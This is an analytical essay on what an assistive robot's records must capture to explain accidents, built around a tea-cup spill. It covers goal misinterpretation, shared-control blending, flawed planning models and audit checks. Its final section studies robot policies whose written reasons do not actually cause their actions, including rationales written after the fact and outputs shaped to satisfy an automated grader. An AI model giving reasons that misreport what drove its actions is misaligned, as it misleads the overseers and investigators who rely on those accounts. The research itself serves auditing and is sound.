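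Even the kind of goal can be ambiguous, so the same decoded command can lead to two different valid plans. If "release" means "the hand should be empty", the shortest plan is to open the gripper wherever it is, even if that spills tea on the user. If it means "the cup should be on the table", the arm has to move to the table first.

If the software picks the wrong goal, the later parts of the record still look correct, because every precondition holds, every causal link is intact, and the plan passes its checks. The record therefore has to show the goal separately, along with the rule or model that produced it and the other interpretations that were available. *NOIR 2.0* avoids part of the problem because its users choose the object, action and position separately.

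A sentence contains more information than a one-word command, but it also leaves more room for misreading. The most thorough attempt to make the interpretation visible is LIMP, which Quartey developed with three colleagues and presents again in his thesis. A language model turns the user's instruction into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for which things must happen, and in what order. "Bring the tea to the table, but keep it away from my lap" would become something like

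(not over lap) until (tea on table and not over lap)

"Until" here means that the tea reaches the table and that the arm is never over the lap on the way. Small differences between an instruction and its formula matter. Quartey gives the formula "eventually the kitchen, and from then on eventually the fridge", which resembles "go to the kitchen, then the fridge" but also allows the robot to visit the fridge first, as long as it goes there again after the kitchen.

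Before planning, LIMP shows the user the objects it extracted from the instruction and an English description of each stage of the task, and asks whether they match what she meant. If she says no and explains the mistake, the language model writes a new formula for the planner. Fixed rules generate the English description from the formula, so she is checking what the planner will receive. If the language model described its own reading instead, the description might not match the formula.

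A user can still approve a description that the robot applies to the wrong object. LIMP works out "left of" and "in front of" from the coordinate axes of its map, not from where the user is sitting. If she faces the other way and asks for the cup to the left of the kettle, she will approve "cup left of kettle" on the screen, and the robot will fetch the cup on her right. LIMP also displays the chosen objects in a 3D view, where she could notice the mistake, but the version that Quartey reports gives her no way to correct it there. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (2024), the original LIMP paper, adds that the system assumes nothing has moved since the robot mapped the room. If a carer has moved the cup, the record will contain the right description with an outdated position.

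Quartey tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments, with no one correcting its first interpretation. His percentages imply that about 118 led to a plan that met all the requirements, compared with about 95 and 82 for two systems in which the language model wrote the steps or a program directly. The difference came from instructions with complicated ordering or things to avoid. On the 39 that combined ordering with spatial descriptions, LIMP succeeded 79% of the time and the other two succeeded 38% of the time. LIMP did worse than one of them (76% against 96%) on loosely worded requests, such as one for "something I would like" from a person who likes fruit.

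All three systems used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their scores are weak evidence of how often a current model would misread an instruction. The scores do show that an explicit formula can be wrong. About one instruction in five went wrong somewhere between the sentence and the plan, and a plan that follows from a mistranslated formula passes every test the planner can apply. Quartey reports that user corrections raised the success rate within a few turns.

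### Do people catch the mistakes?

Showing users an interpretation of their request is useful only if they notice what is wrong with it. In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) studied 61 people, recruited online, as they revised their own requests to a robot. The participants saw a map of a simulated hospital and went through five stages. They wrote a request in ordinary language, then built a list of steps by dragging actions onto a timeline. Software removed the steps that later ones already implied, such as walking to the medicine before picking it up. The participants could restore a removed step or delete a remaining one. Finally, they marked whether each step mattered in itself or only for its result, and which steps could happen in any order.

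Thirty of the 61 users had a set task, which was to get ibuprofen to a patient and an X-ray file to a doctor. The other 31 chose their own tasks. The table gives the average number of steps. The robot's plan is longer than the user's list because the planner adds the steps that the list leaves out.

| | As first built | After the software's cuts | After the user's edits | After marking results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
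| Set task: user's list | 9.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 | unchanged |
| Set task: robot's plan | 22.3 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 19.1 |
| Set task: plan with objects moved | 25.1 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| Own task: user's list | 5.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 | unchanged |
| Own task: robot's plan | 10.7 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Own task: plan with objects moved | 11.5 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the software, which roughly halved the lists. The shorter lists also worked better when Li and Porfirio moved objects around the hospital. The users' own edits did not significantly change the length of the lists or the plans, although 12 of 28 people in the set task and 17 of 30 in the other changed at least one step. Marking results shortened the plans by a further 15% in one comparison, the set task with objects moved.

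Length measures efficiency, however, and an auditor cares more about whether the request was right, which can be checked only for the set task. After the software's cuts, 21 of the 28 lists achieved both goals, 5 achieved one, and 2 achieved neither. The counts were the same after users reviewed and edited the lists.

This discouraging result is weaker evidence against user review than it looks. Participants could restore or delete steps at the review stage, but they had to go back to an earlier page to add one they had forgotten, which some found awkward. They also never saw the robot act, and two asked to. A simulation in which the doctor ends up without the X-ray file might well have prompted more corrections. Li and Porfirio warn that their software does not detect a user's mistake and may silently pass it on.

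The study also shows that wording is a poor indicator of what people want. Among those who chose their own task, 22 used words such as "then" or "and" that suggest a fixed or a free order. Only 13 of them later arranged any of their steps as the words suggested. In the set task, which had no required order, one participant insisted that the patient should get the medicine first. Software that turned every "then" into a strict requirement would often record constraints that users did not care about, and it would miss others that mattered to them.

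A trace should therefore keep the original wording of the request, the software's interpretation, and each change to either, with the name of whoever made it. If the woman clicked "yes" on a list that the software had shortened, an investigator needs to see what it had removed.

### The tea cup in GUARDIAN's model

Kim and Parker Jones print GUARDIAN's whole PDDL domain, which has four actions, so a reader can trace the accident through it by hand.

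| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Robot at the place, item at the place, hand empty | Robot holds the item | Hand empty, item at the place |
| Release | Robot at the place, robot holds the item | Item at the place, hand empty | Robot holds the item |
| Move to | Place reachable, configuration safe | Robot at the place | Nothing |
| Rotate | Robot in the old orientation, rotation valid, configuration safe | Robot in the new orientation | Robot in the old orientation |

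Suppose the software stores a place called "over lap", and the arm is there with the cup. "Release" requires the robot to be at a place and holding the item. Both are true, so the action is valid, and the model then lists the cup as being "at over lap", even though it can't rest there. The domain has no facts about people, surfaces or hot liquids. It has a fact called "safe configuration", but "release" doesn't require it. No action can change that fact, so it keeps its starting value for the whole plan.

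The monitor also checks each finished plan for reachable objects, safe configurations and valid transitions. Kim and Parker Jones name these checks without defining them, so a working version might have blocked a release over a lap. Their results don't show whether it would have. Without the plan checks, EEGNet's safety rate fell from 94.2% to 92.5%, but the paper describes no objects or places that the plans in this test could have involved. The software probably did not compute a new plan for each reading, because the paper reports less than a millisecond from EEG input to action, and Fast Downward, the planner it names, normally takes longer than that just to start.

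The domain lets an investigator rule out one explanation of the accident, that the planner carried out a correctly decoded "rotate" by putting the cup down and gripping it again. In this domain, "rotate" turns the robot and can be done while it holds something, so a shortest plan for it never includes a release. If the goal had been to turn the cup itself, the planner would have found no plan, because no action changes an item's orientation. So if this domain was running and the planner looked for shortest plans, the release came from a goal that required one, and the investigator should examine the decoder and how the software set the goal.

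The other fault is in "move to", which adds the new place but never removes the old one. Take the earlier task again, with the arm at the table and the tea on the counter. After the arm moves to the counter, the model has it both at the counter and at the table. It grasps the tea at the counter. To release the tea at the table, the robot must be "at the table", and according to the model it still is. The planner can therefore leave out the return journey:

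1. Move to the counter.
2. Grasp the tea at the counter.
3. Release the tea at the table.

This plan is valid and one step shorter than the correct one, so a planner that looks for the shortest plan would choose it. The real gripper would close on the cup and open again without leaving the counter, while the model listed the tea as delivered. That does no harm here, but suppose the arm has picked up the tea at the counter and carried it over the woman's lap, and the goal is now to put it back. The model allows "release the tea at the counter" immediately, so the gripper would open over her lap while the record showed the cup on the counter.

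The causal links don't help, because in the model an earlier step (or the starting state) put the arm at the counter and nothing has changed this since. Replay, which means recomputing the state from the recorded inputs, reproduces the error. An investigator who asks where the arm was when the gripper opened finds two locations and has to check the joint positions to learn which is true. The cup's location is also missing, because the model assigns no location to a held item. Sridharan's model includes a rule that anything the robot is holding has the same location as the robot.

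A trace is arguably only as accurate as the model behind it. A complete record from this domain could mislead an investigator more than a sparse log would, because it gives a tidy reason for each step. But anyone who can read PDDL can find the faults in the four short actions without access to the robot or its maker, and could hardly do the same with the weights of a trained network. Comparing predictions with observations, as Sridharan's robot does, would also expose the second fault the first time the arm moved, because the sensors would show that the arm had left the table and the model would not.

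That comparison works only for things the model represents. It would flag a cup that turned up on the floor, but not a scald, because the model contains no fact that a scald could contradict. Someone has to notice that the model omits laps and hot tea, and noticing this before an accident is much harder than spotting a missing line.

Both repairs are short. "Move to" needs another blank for the place the robot is leaving, and an effect stating that the robot is no longer there. The domain already declares an unused fact called "valid transition", with a "from" and a "to", so Kim and Parker Jones may have meant to write the action this way. "Release" needs a precondition that there is a surface underneath, like the one in the put-down action above. The manufacturer would also have to keep the old file, because replaying the accident with the corrected file would show the robot keeping its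 gripper closed.

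## Recording who or what moved the robot

Even a complete record of the plan does not show who or what moved the arm. The cup may have ended up over the woman's lap because she steered it there, the robot's software did, both did together, or someone took over by remote control. In shared control, the robot combines the user's command with its own and sends only the result to the motors.

### How two commands become one

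Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, describe many kinds of robotic assistance with one formula, called policy blending, which they developed further in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013):

executed command = (1 − α) × user command + α × robot command

The robot's command comes from its prediction of what the user is trying to do. The arbitration value α ranges from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the robot does.

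Suppose the woman steers the arm sideways at 0.10 m/s, the robot wants to go forward at 0.10 m/s, and α is 0.7. The arm then moves sideways at 0.03 m/s and forward at 0.07 m/s. A log that holds only this executed command can't tell an investigator who wanted what, because many other combinations produce the same movement:

- α was 0, and she steered in exactly this direction herself.
- α was 1, and the robot chose the direction without her.
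- α was 0.5, she steered sideways and backward at 0.06 m/s each, and the robot pushed forward at 0.20 m/s.

In the last case, she was pulling away from the place where the arm went. For movement in a plane, the executed command supplies two numbers, but the investigator needs five (two for each input, plus α), so the trace has to include both inputs and α. The investigator could usually calculate α from the inputs and the executed command, but storing it as well provides a check. If the inputs, α and the executed command don't fit the formula, something else changed the command, such as a speed limit or an input that arrived late.

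*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a system in which α rises with the robot's confidence in its reading of the user's intent, up to a limit of 0.8. The limit ensures that the user always keeps some control, and she can hand control to the robot by giving no input. If she gives no input while α is 0.8, the arm moves at 80% of the robot's chosen speed, and all of that movement comes from the robot. An entry of "α = 0.8" could therefore be misread as showing that the user contributed a fifth of the movement.

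A system may also use several values of α at once, and an investigator may be unable to recompute them later. *BlenDAgger* (2026) lets a person step in to correct a learned policy and sets the balance between them separately for different groups of controls. The person gets more control when her command differs more from the policy's, when she pushes harder, or when the policy is less certain. The software measures that uncertainty as the distance from the current observation to the tenth-nearest example in the policy's training data. An investigator without the training data could not repeat this calculation, so the system has to record the values in the trace at the time.

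*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) points out that mixing the user's and the robot's commands can also give a worse result than following either one alone. If the user steers to the left of a glass and the robot steers to the right, averaging their commands sends the robot straight into the glass. Both inputs would look sensible in the record, and the fault would lie in combining them.

*Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) distinguishes blending from policy shaping, in which the user's command is one input to the robot's policy and only the policy's output reaches the motors. Systems that use policy shaping instead of blending have no α to record. To find out how much the user's command mattered, an investigator would have to rerun the policy with a different command, as Li and colleagues did when they swapped the brain signals in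 their grasping test.

### What if the robot had not helped?

With both inputs recorded, an investigator can set α to 0 and calculate where the arm would have gone on the user's commands alone. This counterfactual replay separates the user's part from the robot's only for the first instant. After that it becomes misleading, because the user's later commands were reactions to what the arm was doing.

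Suppose the woman wants to move the cup sideways to a side table, but the robot predicts that she wants it on a shelf in front of her. After one second, she notices the arm going forward and steers backward to stop it.

| | Her command | Robot's command | Actual movement (α = 0.7) | Replay (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First second | 10 cm sideways | 10 cm forward | 3 cm sideways, 7 cm forward | 10 cm sideways |
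| Second second | 10 cm backward | 10 cm forward | 4 cm forward | 10 cm backward |
| Total | | | 3 cm sideways, 11 cm forward | 10 cm sideways, 10 cm backward |

According to the replay, she would have brought hot tea 10 cm closer to her body. But she steered backward only because the robot was moving forward, and she would presumably have kept going sideways otherwise.

Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students use camera-tracked body movements to steer a robot arm and grasp one of two objects on a table. Each student tried a "timid" mode, in which the robot never took over completely, and an "aggressive" mode, in which it took charge as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. When the aggressive robot headed for the wrong object, the students quickly moved against it to regain control. Wrong predictions added about 30 seconds to a task, and tasks took about 28 seconds on average.

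Other students had the opposite reaction. They followed the aggressive robot's motion without realising that they were not in control, and thought the robot was matching their movements very well. Replaying their commands with α at 0 would produce a path close to the one the robot took, so an investigator would wrongly conclude that the students had chosen it.

The replay is therefore reliable only for the time before the user could have reacted, perhaps a few tenths of a second with a joystick and longer with EEG. The robot's contribution changes too, because its prediction and confidence both depend on the arm's position and what the user has done so far. Li and colleagues' swap avoided this problem because there was no live user to respond.

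The recorded inputs are more useful for finding disagreement. If the user's command opposes the robot's for half a second or more, she was probably objecting, and software can flag these periods automatically. A lack of opposing commands, like the lack of a veto, is weak evidence that she agreed, because she may not have noticed who was in control, as happened with the students.

### What a copilot adds

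A fairer comparison is to have the same person do the task with the assistance switched off. Averaged over many attempts, this shows how much the person's results depend on the robot's assistance, but it can't show what happened in a single accident.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, made such a comparison for people who controlled a cursor and a robot arm by EEG. Their copilot is software that infers what the user is trying to do and helps to complete it. According to the abstract, a participant with paralysis hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times the rate without the copilot. The participant also used the arm to move randomly chosen blocks to randomly chosen places, one after another, which was impossible without the copilot. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting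 User Intent* (2025) shows a participant moving four blocks with the arm. Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) describes the participant as having paraplegia. Paraplegia usually leaves the arms working, so the results may not carry over to someone like the woman with the tea cup.

At 3.9 times the participant's unaided rate, about 74% of the cursor hits (2.9 out of every 3.9) are ones the participant would not have made alone in the same time. In the arm task, the figure is 100%. These figures don't measure the copilot's share of the credit, because a copilot that can move a block still needs information about which block to move and where to put it. With blocks and places chosen at random, the copilot couldn't have learned a usual order, so regular success would show that the participant was supplying the choice.

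The credit is therefore better divided by decision than by percentage. The user chose the block, and the copilot made it possible to get it there. A trace can record these separately, with one entry for the source of the goal and another for the source of the path. (An accident divides in the same way, although who should answer for it is a further question.)

At home, the source of the goal is harder to establish because a copilot could often guess the next object from routine, as in *NOIR 2.0*. Li and colleagues' swap test would show how much the copilot relied on the user's signal. If it still reaches for the cup nine times out of ten when given a signal from another occasion, its reaching for the cup on the day of the accident is weak evidence of what the user wanted.

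### Who decided to start?

*NeuroCommitSSM* decodes a person's decision to act now, as distinct from an intention to act later. It describes recordings from 32 adults who wore eight EEG electrodes, four muscle sensors on the arm and eye-tracking glasses while they did five tasks, such as picking up a clock and switching on a fan.

Every quarter of a second, a network processes the last two seconds of all three signals. It estimates whether the person is resting or acting and which of the five tasks she is doing, and produces a commit score between 0 and 1. The software sets the score to 0 if the probability of acting is too low. A commit starts only after the score stays above an upper threshold for several windows in a row, and ends only when the score drops below a lower threshold, so brief spikes and dips don't start or stop the arm.

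A supervisor with three states, HOLD, ASSIST and COMMIT, then decides whether the arm may move. It checks feasibility in two ways: the camera must have a stable view of the target with no obstacle too close, and the arm must have a collision-free path that its joints can follow. The arm starts only when there is a commit and both checks have held for a set time, and it aborts if either check fails on the way. The paper doesn't define ASSIST precisely, but its results suggest that the robot uses this state to reach a feasible starting point. If the arm moves during ASSIST, that movement needs its own label in the trace, because the user had not yet cleared the robot to start the task.

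On people not in its training data, the network distinguished rest from action with 95% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two) and produced 0.75 false commits per 1,000 windows of rest. At four windows per second, that is about 11 false commits per hour of rest, before the feasibility checks.

The team then tested the supervisor on a Kinova Gen3, a commercial robot arm. They replayed 42 recorded trials under four versions of the supervisor, so the people in the recordings could not react to the arm. A false start is a movement that began while the person was resting. The last column is not in the paper. The paper's average time counts every failed trial as 0 seconds, which makes the more successful versions look slower.

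| Arm starts when there is | False starts | Starts without a valid target | Success | Average time of successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A commit | 11.9% | 100% | 40.5% | 42 s |
| A feasible target | 100% | 0% | 42.9% | 45 s |
| Both | 7.1% | 0% | 73.8% | 46 s |
| Both, with ASSIST and a stable target | 2.4% | 0% | 97.6% | 47 s |

The second row matters most for a trace. A robot that moves whenever it can always starts before the person wants it to, so a record of passed feasibility checks is not evidence that the person wanted it to move. The full supervisor had one false start and one failure in 42 trials, and it was hardly slower than the others.

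The paper doesn't explain why the robot trials succeeded so much more often than the tests on recordings would suggest. In those tests, only about 30% of trials produced a commit, because the thresholds were deliberately strict. The full supervisor needs a commit to start, yet 41 of its 42 trials succeeded. The robot trials came from two other people, whose signals may have been unusually clear, or the team may have selected trials that contained a commit.

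If 30% is closer to what users would get at home, the absence of a commit is weak evidence of what the person wanted. The figures are worse for someone who can't move her arms, because the muscle sensors would pick up little. With EEG alone, balanced accuracy was 78.5%, and about 18% of trials produced a commit.

The commit score also doesn't show which task she wanted to start. The network identified the task correctly about 66% of the time for new people, compared with 20% by guessing. The paper argues that these errors don't affect the safety of starting, because the supervisor doesn't use the task prediction to decide when to move. That is true of the timing, but the arm can still spill the tea if it starts the wrong task.

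The entry for a start should therefore include the commit score, both thresholds, each feasibility result, and the time of every state change. The times matter because the arm starts when the last condition is met. Suppose the woman's score crosses the upper threshold at 14:02:03, but the camera doesn't get a stable view of the cup until 14:02:06. By then her score may have been falling for three seconds without reaching the lower threshold. An entry that reads "user committed, arm started" wouldn't show that the arm's start time depended on when the camera got a stable view.

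### When somebody else takes over

A remote operator can help when the robot gets stuck, which adds a third possible source of movement. The trace then has to show who was in control at each moment, who asked for the handover, and who accepted it.

Blending shifts control gradually, rather than at one instant as a plain switch does. *BlenDAgger* smooths the balance over successive time steps so that the person who steps in can adjust to the changing amount of control. Just after an operator touches the controls, the policy may still be doing most of the steering. If the gripper opens then, the log entry "operator took over at 14:02:07" would wrongly attribute the movement to the operator. The record needs the operator's command, the policy's command and the balance between them, as it does for the user.

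An operator in another building also sees the room with a delay. If the video takes half a second to arrive and the arm is moving at 0.07 m/s, the arm is 3.5 cm further on than it appears on the operator's screen. A command that looks careless when compared with the robot's camera images may have been reasonable given what the operator saw. The trace should therefore identify the image on the operator's screen when each command was sent, and the time the robot received the command.

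The trace also needs to record whether the user could still stop the arm while the operator was steering, and whether anything showed her that a person had taken over. If she believed she was steering, her commands during that period mean something different than if she knew she was not.

An operator's influence can also outlast the session. *BlenDAgger* uses interactive imitation learning, in which a person's corrections become training examples for the policy. A movement the policy makes on its own in June may result from an operator's correction in March. To trace the movement to that correction, the manufacturer has to record which corrections went into each version of the policy.

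### Did the movement have the expected effect?

Knowing who moved the arm doesn't tell us whether the movement did what it was supposed to do. Sridharan's robot could check this against the predictions of its symbolic model. A learned policy normally produces only movements, without predictions to check them against. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (Quartey, Castro and colleagues, 2026) presents PACTS, a method that adds these predictions.

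A PACTS policy generates a short sequence of movements together with the probability, at each step, that each condition on a list will be true. As the arm lowers a cup, for example, the probability of "cup on table" might rise from 0.02 to 0.95 while that of "holding cup" falls. The robot carries out the first movement or first few, takes a new camera image, and generates both sequences again. A planner treats any condition with a probability above 0.5 as true and chooses the next skill accordingly.

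This makes a stream of motor commands readable to an investigator and gives a forecast at each step to compare with what happened. As with the decoder's posterior, it is best to keep the probabilities themselves, because converting them to true/false values would turn both 0.51 and 0.99 into "true".

In a simulated task of pushing two blocks past a barrier, the best version of PACTS predicted the conditions with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for a separate network that made only these predictions. In one demonstration, the experimenters shut the barrier again while the robot was working. The software detected that its plan no longer applied, and the robot reopened the barrier and finished. On two simulated kitchen tasks, PACTS predicted conditions more accurately in two of four network designs, but the robot did slightly worse at the task itself in three of the four. These results are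 averages over only seven runs per task, so the small differences mean little. Quartey and colleagues also had a real arm pack coloured cubes, but they give no success rates for it.

The published algorithm has a weakness as an audit check: it uses the policy's own forecast for the next step, made before the new camera image arrives, to check whether a skill has achieved its effects. The next forecast takes the new image into account, so an error in the middle of a task may be detected. But the loop ends once the goal is true in the forecast, so the final entry, "cup on table", may be a prediction that no sensor confirmed. A trace should mark it as a prediction until a separate observation supports it.

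RobAuditor uses the records of a finished or ongoing task to check whether each action succeeded. Kenghagho, Weibel and colleagues (2025) built it for robots that test medical products for sterility, which requires written proof of each step. The robot sends its actions, sensor readings and movements to RobAuditor, which re-enacts them in a digital twin (a simulated copy of the robot and its surroundings) and stores the result as a structured account of the task. When somebody asks about an action, RobAuditor selects checking programs suited to that action, the objects and the available sensors. Each program returns a verdict of success or failure, a confidence level, an explanation and, if needed, a recovery plan. RobAuditor merges these results and can produce a PDF of the whole history.

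In the demonstration, a robot failed to grasp a transparent canister because a person had unexpectedly moved it. The audit trail recorded the failure, and the robot then carried out the recovery plan and inserted the canister. Kenghagho and colleagues call this a proof of concept and do not report how often the verdicts were correct. An assistive robot would face much more varied tasks than those in a sterility test.

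When RobAuditor merges verdicts on the parts of a task, it can also turn several successes into an unexplained failure. It multiplies the verdicts' confidences, counts the task as successful if the product is above 0.5, and keeps only the explanations that agree with the merged verdict. Suppose there are four verdicts, all "success" with a confidence of 0.8. The product is 0.41, so the merged verdict is "failure" with a confidence of 0.59. None of the four explanations describes a failure, so the software drops them all. A later step combines this result with a check of whether the task was feasible and might correct it, but an investigator could still find a recorded failure with no explanation. The trace should therefore keep the separate verdicts.

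Kenghagho and colleagues acknowledge that the confidences reflect the judgement of the people who wrote the checking programs, and suggest learning success rates from past tasks instead.

### When the check repeats the mistake

A comparison of predicted and observed effects is only as reliable as the observation. Suppose the camera places the edge of the table 15 cm too close to the woman. The planner computes that the cup is above the table, the policy predicts "cup on table" after the release, and a program that checks the result using the same camera data also records "cup on table". All three entries agree, even though the tea has spilled in her lap.

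The eye tracker in *MindEye-OmniAssist* has the same problem, since it detects both the user's choice and her answer. Further checks add little if they all rely on the same faulty position.

*Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider system around RobAuditor. The system simulates the outcome of an action beforehand, compares it with what the robot observes afterwards, and generates an explanation of any mismatch. It partly compares the images themselves, so it can catch some errors in recognising objects. But if the digital twin and the observation share the same wrong position, the system may find no mismatch. It also logs which vision methods the robot tried and each method's confidence score, which would help an investigator find the original misreading.

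RobAuditor also relies on the robot to label its own actions. Kenghagho and colleagues intended it to infer those actions from movements and sensor data alone, but had not yet integrated that part. If the robot's software reports "placing cup on table" while the gripper opens over a lap, RobAuditor's account starts from the wrong label, and the checks have to be good enough to reject it.

The remedy is to use at least one sensor that played no part in the original decision. RobAuditor allows this, and its sample settings for checking a grasp give the most weight to touch sensors in the gripper and the positions of the joints. In the tea-cup case, the joint positions could again help establish where the gripper was, whatever the camera showed. The trace should list the sensors and models used in each check, so that a reader can see whether two checks that agree had the same source.

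## Whether reasons written by a language model explain the action

Some robots produce written reasons for their actions. The feeding system FEAST uses a language model to turn a spoken request into changes to its plan, and some learned policies write a few sentences before each movement. Suppose the arm with the tea cup ran such a policy, and the last entry before the gripper opened reads "The cup is above the table. Release the cup." The mistake in that entry seems to explain the accident, but the gripper might have opened even if the policy had written something else.

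A trace can contain three kinds of reason, which look much the same in a printed report:

| Kind of reason | How it arises | Could it have caused the movement? |
|---|---|---|
| Executed derivation | A planner or behaviour tree applies written rules, and the robot carries out the result | Yes, and anyone with the files can rerun it |
| Text before the action | A model writes the text, then computes the movement with the text as one of its inputs | Possibly |
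| Text after the action | A model writes the text once the movement is already fixed | No |

The causal links in a symbolic plan belong in the first row. Most of the difficulty is in the second.

### How a policy comes to write reasons

A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that receives camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. Given the instruction "turn on the stove", it first writes that the stove is on the table, that the knob needs turning and that the arm is close by. It then computes the next ten small movements from the image, the instruction and its own text. After those ten movements, it takes a new image and writes a new text.

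The text is therefore an input to the movement, but the policy doesn't have to use it because the image and the instruction are still available.

The policy learns to write its reasons from examples, which a language model often wrote after the robot had acted. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) gives a model the images and actions from a household robot's successful run and prompts it to write reasoning that leads to each action and is consistent with what the robot did. *R^3* (2026) compares rationales of this kind, written by Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning recorded from the person who collected the data. A policy trained on after-the-fact rationales learns to write plausible justifications, and it may still do so when it writes before acting.

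### What would make a reason the real one

A stated reason is faithful if changing it would change the action. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithful reasoning from reasoning that merely improves performance. Their strict definition also requires the action to change in the way the edited text specifies. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right" in a driving policy's text, the car should turn right, and the camera image should have no route around the text that could restore the original action.

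For the tea cup, the test would go like this:

1. Load the stored images, joint positions and instruction into the same version of the policy.
2. Insert the original text unchanged and compute the movement many times, to check that the replay works and see how much the result varies.
3. Change one claim, such as "release" to "keep holding", and leave everything else alone.
4. Compute the movement again and compare.
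5. Repeat with no text and with nonsense.

If the gripper opens in 96 of 100 runs with the original sentence and in 95 with the edited one, the word "release" did not make it open. If the edit lowers the count to 4, the word probably did. But if nonsense text also lowers the count to 4, the policy may just need coherent text to work.

The second step is easy to skip. When Trinh and colleagues put DeepThinkVLA's own text back in, the first movement changed by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that movement's largest position component, possibly because their method duplicated the markers around the text. They checked this at only one moment of one task.

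A negative result also has two possible explanations. The sentence may be made up, or the policy may have misjudged the edge of the table, and that misjudgement produced both the sentence and the movement. In the second case, "the cup is above the table" correctly describes what went wrong, even though the sentence had no effect on the movement. The investigator can distinguish the two cases by editing the image instead of the text, so that there is clearly no table under the cup, and checking whether the gripper stays shut.

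### Does the movement match the text?

Checking whether a robot's action matches its written plan is simpler than checking whether the plan explains the action, and researchers started there. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a plan and then control a simulated arm to carry it out. With their smallest training set, every written plan for a familiar task was correct. Most failures came from movements that did not follow the plan, such as picking up the cream cheese when the plan named the soup. Reading the plans alone would not have revealed those failures.

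Their remedy, SEAL, has the policy propose ten sequences of movements for each step of the plan. A simulator predicts how each one ends, GPT-4o judges from the images whether the step would be complete, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes. This raised success on familiar tasks to between 94% and 97%. With a new background and camera angle, success was only 45%, though more than 17 points above the next best method. To make these predictions in a home, a robot would need a digital twin or a learned model of its surroundings, which would be less accurate than the simulator.

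SEAL arguably also makes the text more faithful, because the written plan now helps determine which candidate the robot carries out. A different plan would often lead to a different movement. An investigator could check this if the trace stored the rejected candidates and GPT-4o's verdicts.

Foutter and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro check the outputs of driving policies for consistency across five links, from the camera image through the written description and justification to the chosen manoeuvre and the path. On about 20,000 scenes, all five links held in 27.7% of outputs from a policy trained only on annotated examples. Further training for an accurate path raised this to 43.4%, and training that also rewarded consistency raised it to 61.4%. Gemini also labelled the examples used for that reward, so the last figure may partly reflect a policy that learned to produce outputs Gemini accepts.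 Foutter and colleagues also point out that a policy can compute its path without relying on its written reasoning and still write reasoning that matches the path.

They also used an image editor to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 pictures. Their percentages imply that the best policy's path responded properly in 21 scenes, its text in 12, and both in 5. If the two responses were unrelated, both would be proper in about 4 scenes by chance. The paper reports a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5, a published driving model, but that is 5 scenes against 3.

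### What happens when someone changes the text?

Trinh and colleagues used ten simulated tasks that share one scene, so the picture does not reveal which task the robot should do. A program replaced object names with others in the instruction or in the policy's text, and the team ran each combination 600 times.

| Instruction | Text before the action | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
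| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | The policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Correct text inserted | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction, so the 48-point difference between them is good evidence that the text affected what the robot did. The effect was smaller than the team had predicted. They expected the correct text to bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it fell 38 points short. In three other sets of tasks, where the goal is easier to infer from the scene, swapping the objects in the text lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

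In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) got a very different result from the same policy. They kept the instruction correct and ran the same 100 simulated episodes with different texts. The last column gives the share of edited ten-step sequences in which the gripper command differed from the original run.

| Text before the action | Success | Gripper command differed |
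|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% | – |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Claims about holding an object reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Action reversed, such as "grasp" to "release" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Nonsense | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

The differences in success could all be due to chance, but with only 100 episodes, a real effect of up to about 10 points is also possible. The text influenced the gripper, but not in the way its meaning would suggest. Reversing "grasp" and "release" changed the gripper commands about as often as deleting the text.

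Karnik and colleagues also compared the policy's text about grasping or releasing with the movement of the fingers over the next ten steps. The fingers moved as the text described in 9.0% of cases, the opposite way in 14.9%, and by no more than 2 mm in 76.1%. The last figure proves little, since the policy can reasonably generate "grasp the cup" while the arm is still moving toward it. The results for release are more worrying. After the text called for a release, the fingers closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%, so "Release the cup" would be poor evidence of why this policy opened the gripper.

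The two sets of results are consistent if the policy uses the text mainly for information it cannot get elsewhere. When Trinh and colleagues gave the policy a wrong instruction, the inserted text was the only source of the right goal. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the policy did not need the text. A robot's text might therefore explain its choice of object well but the timing of its release poorly. A robot that receives only one-word commands from its user may depend on the text more than either experiment suggests, so the test must use the inputs from the accident.

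A driving policy showed a similar split. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the policy's text with incorrect text. Its score for choosing a direction fell from 72.1% to 11.8%, but the average error in its path rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The direction is a short command that the model could take almost straight from the text, whereas it has to work out the path from the image.

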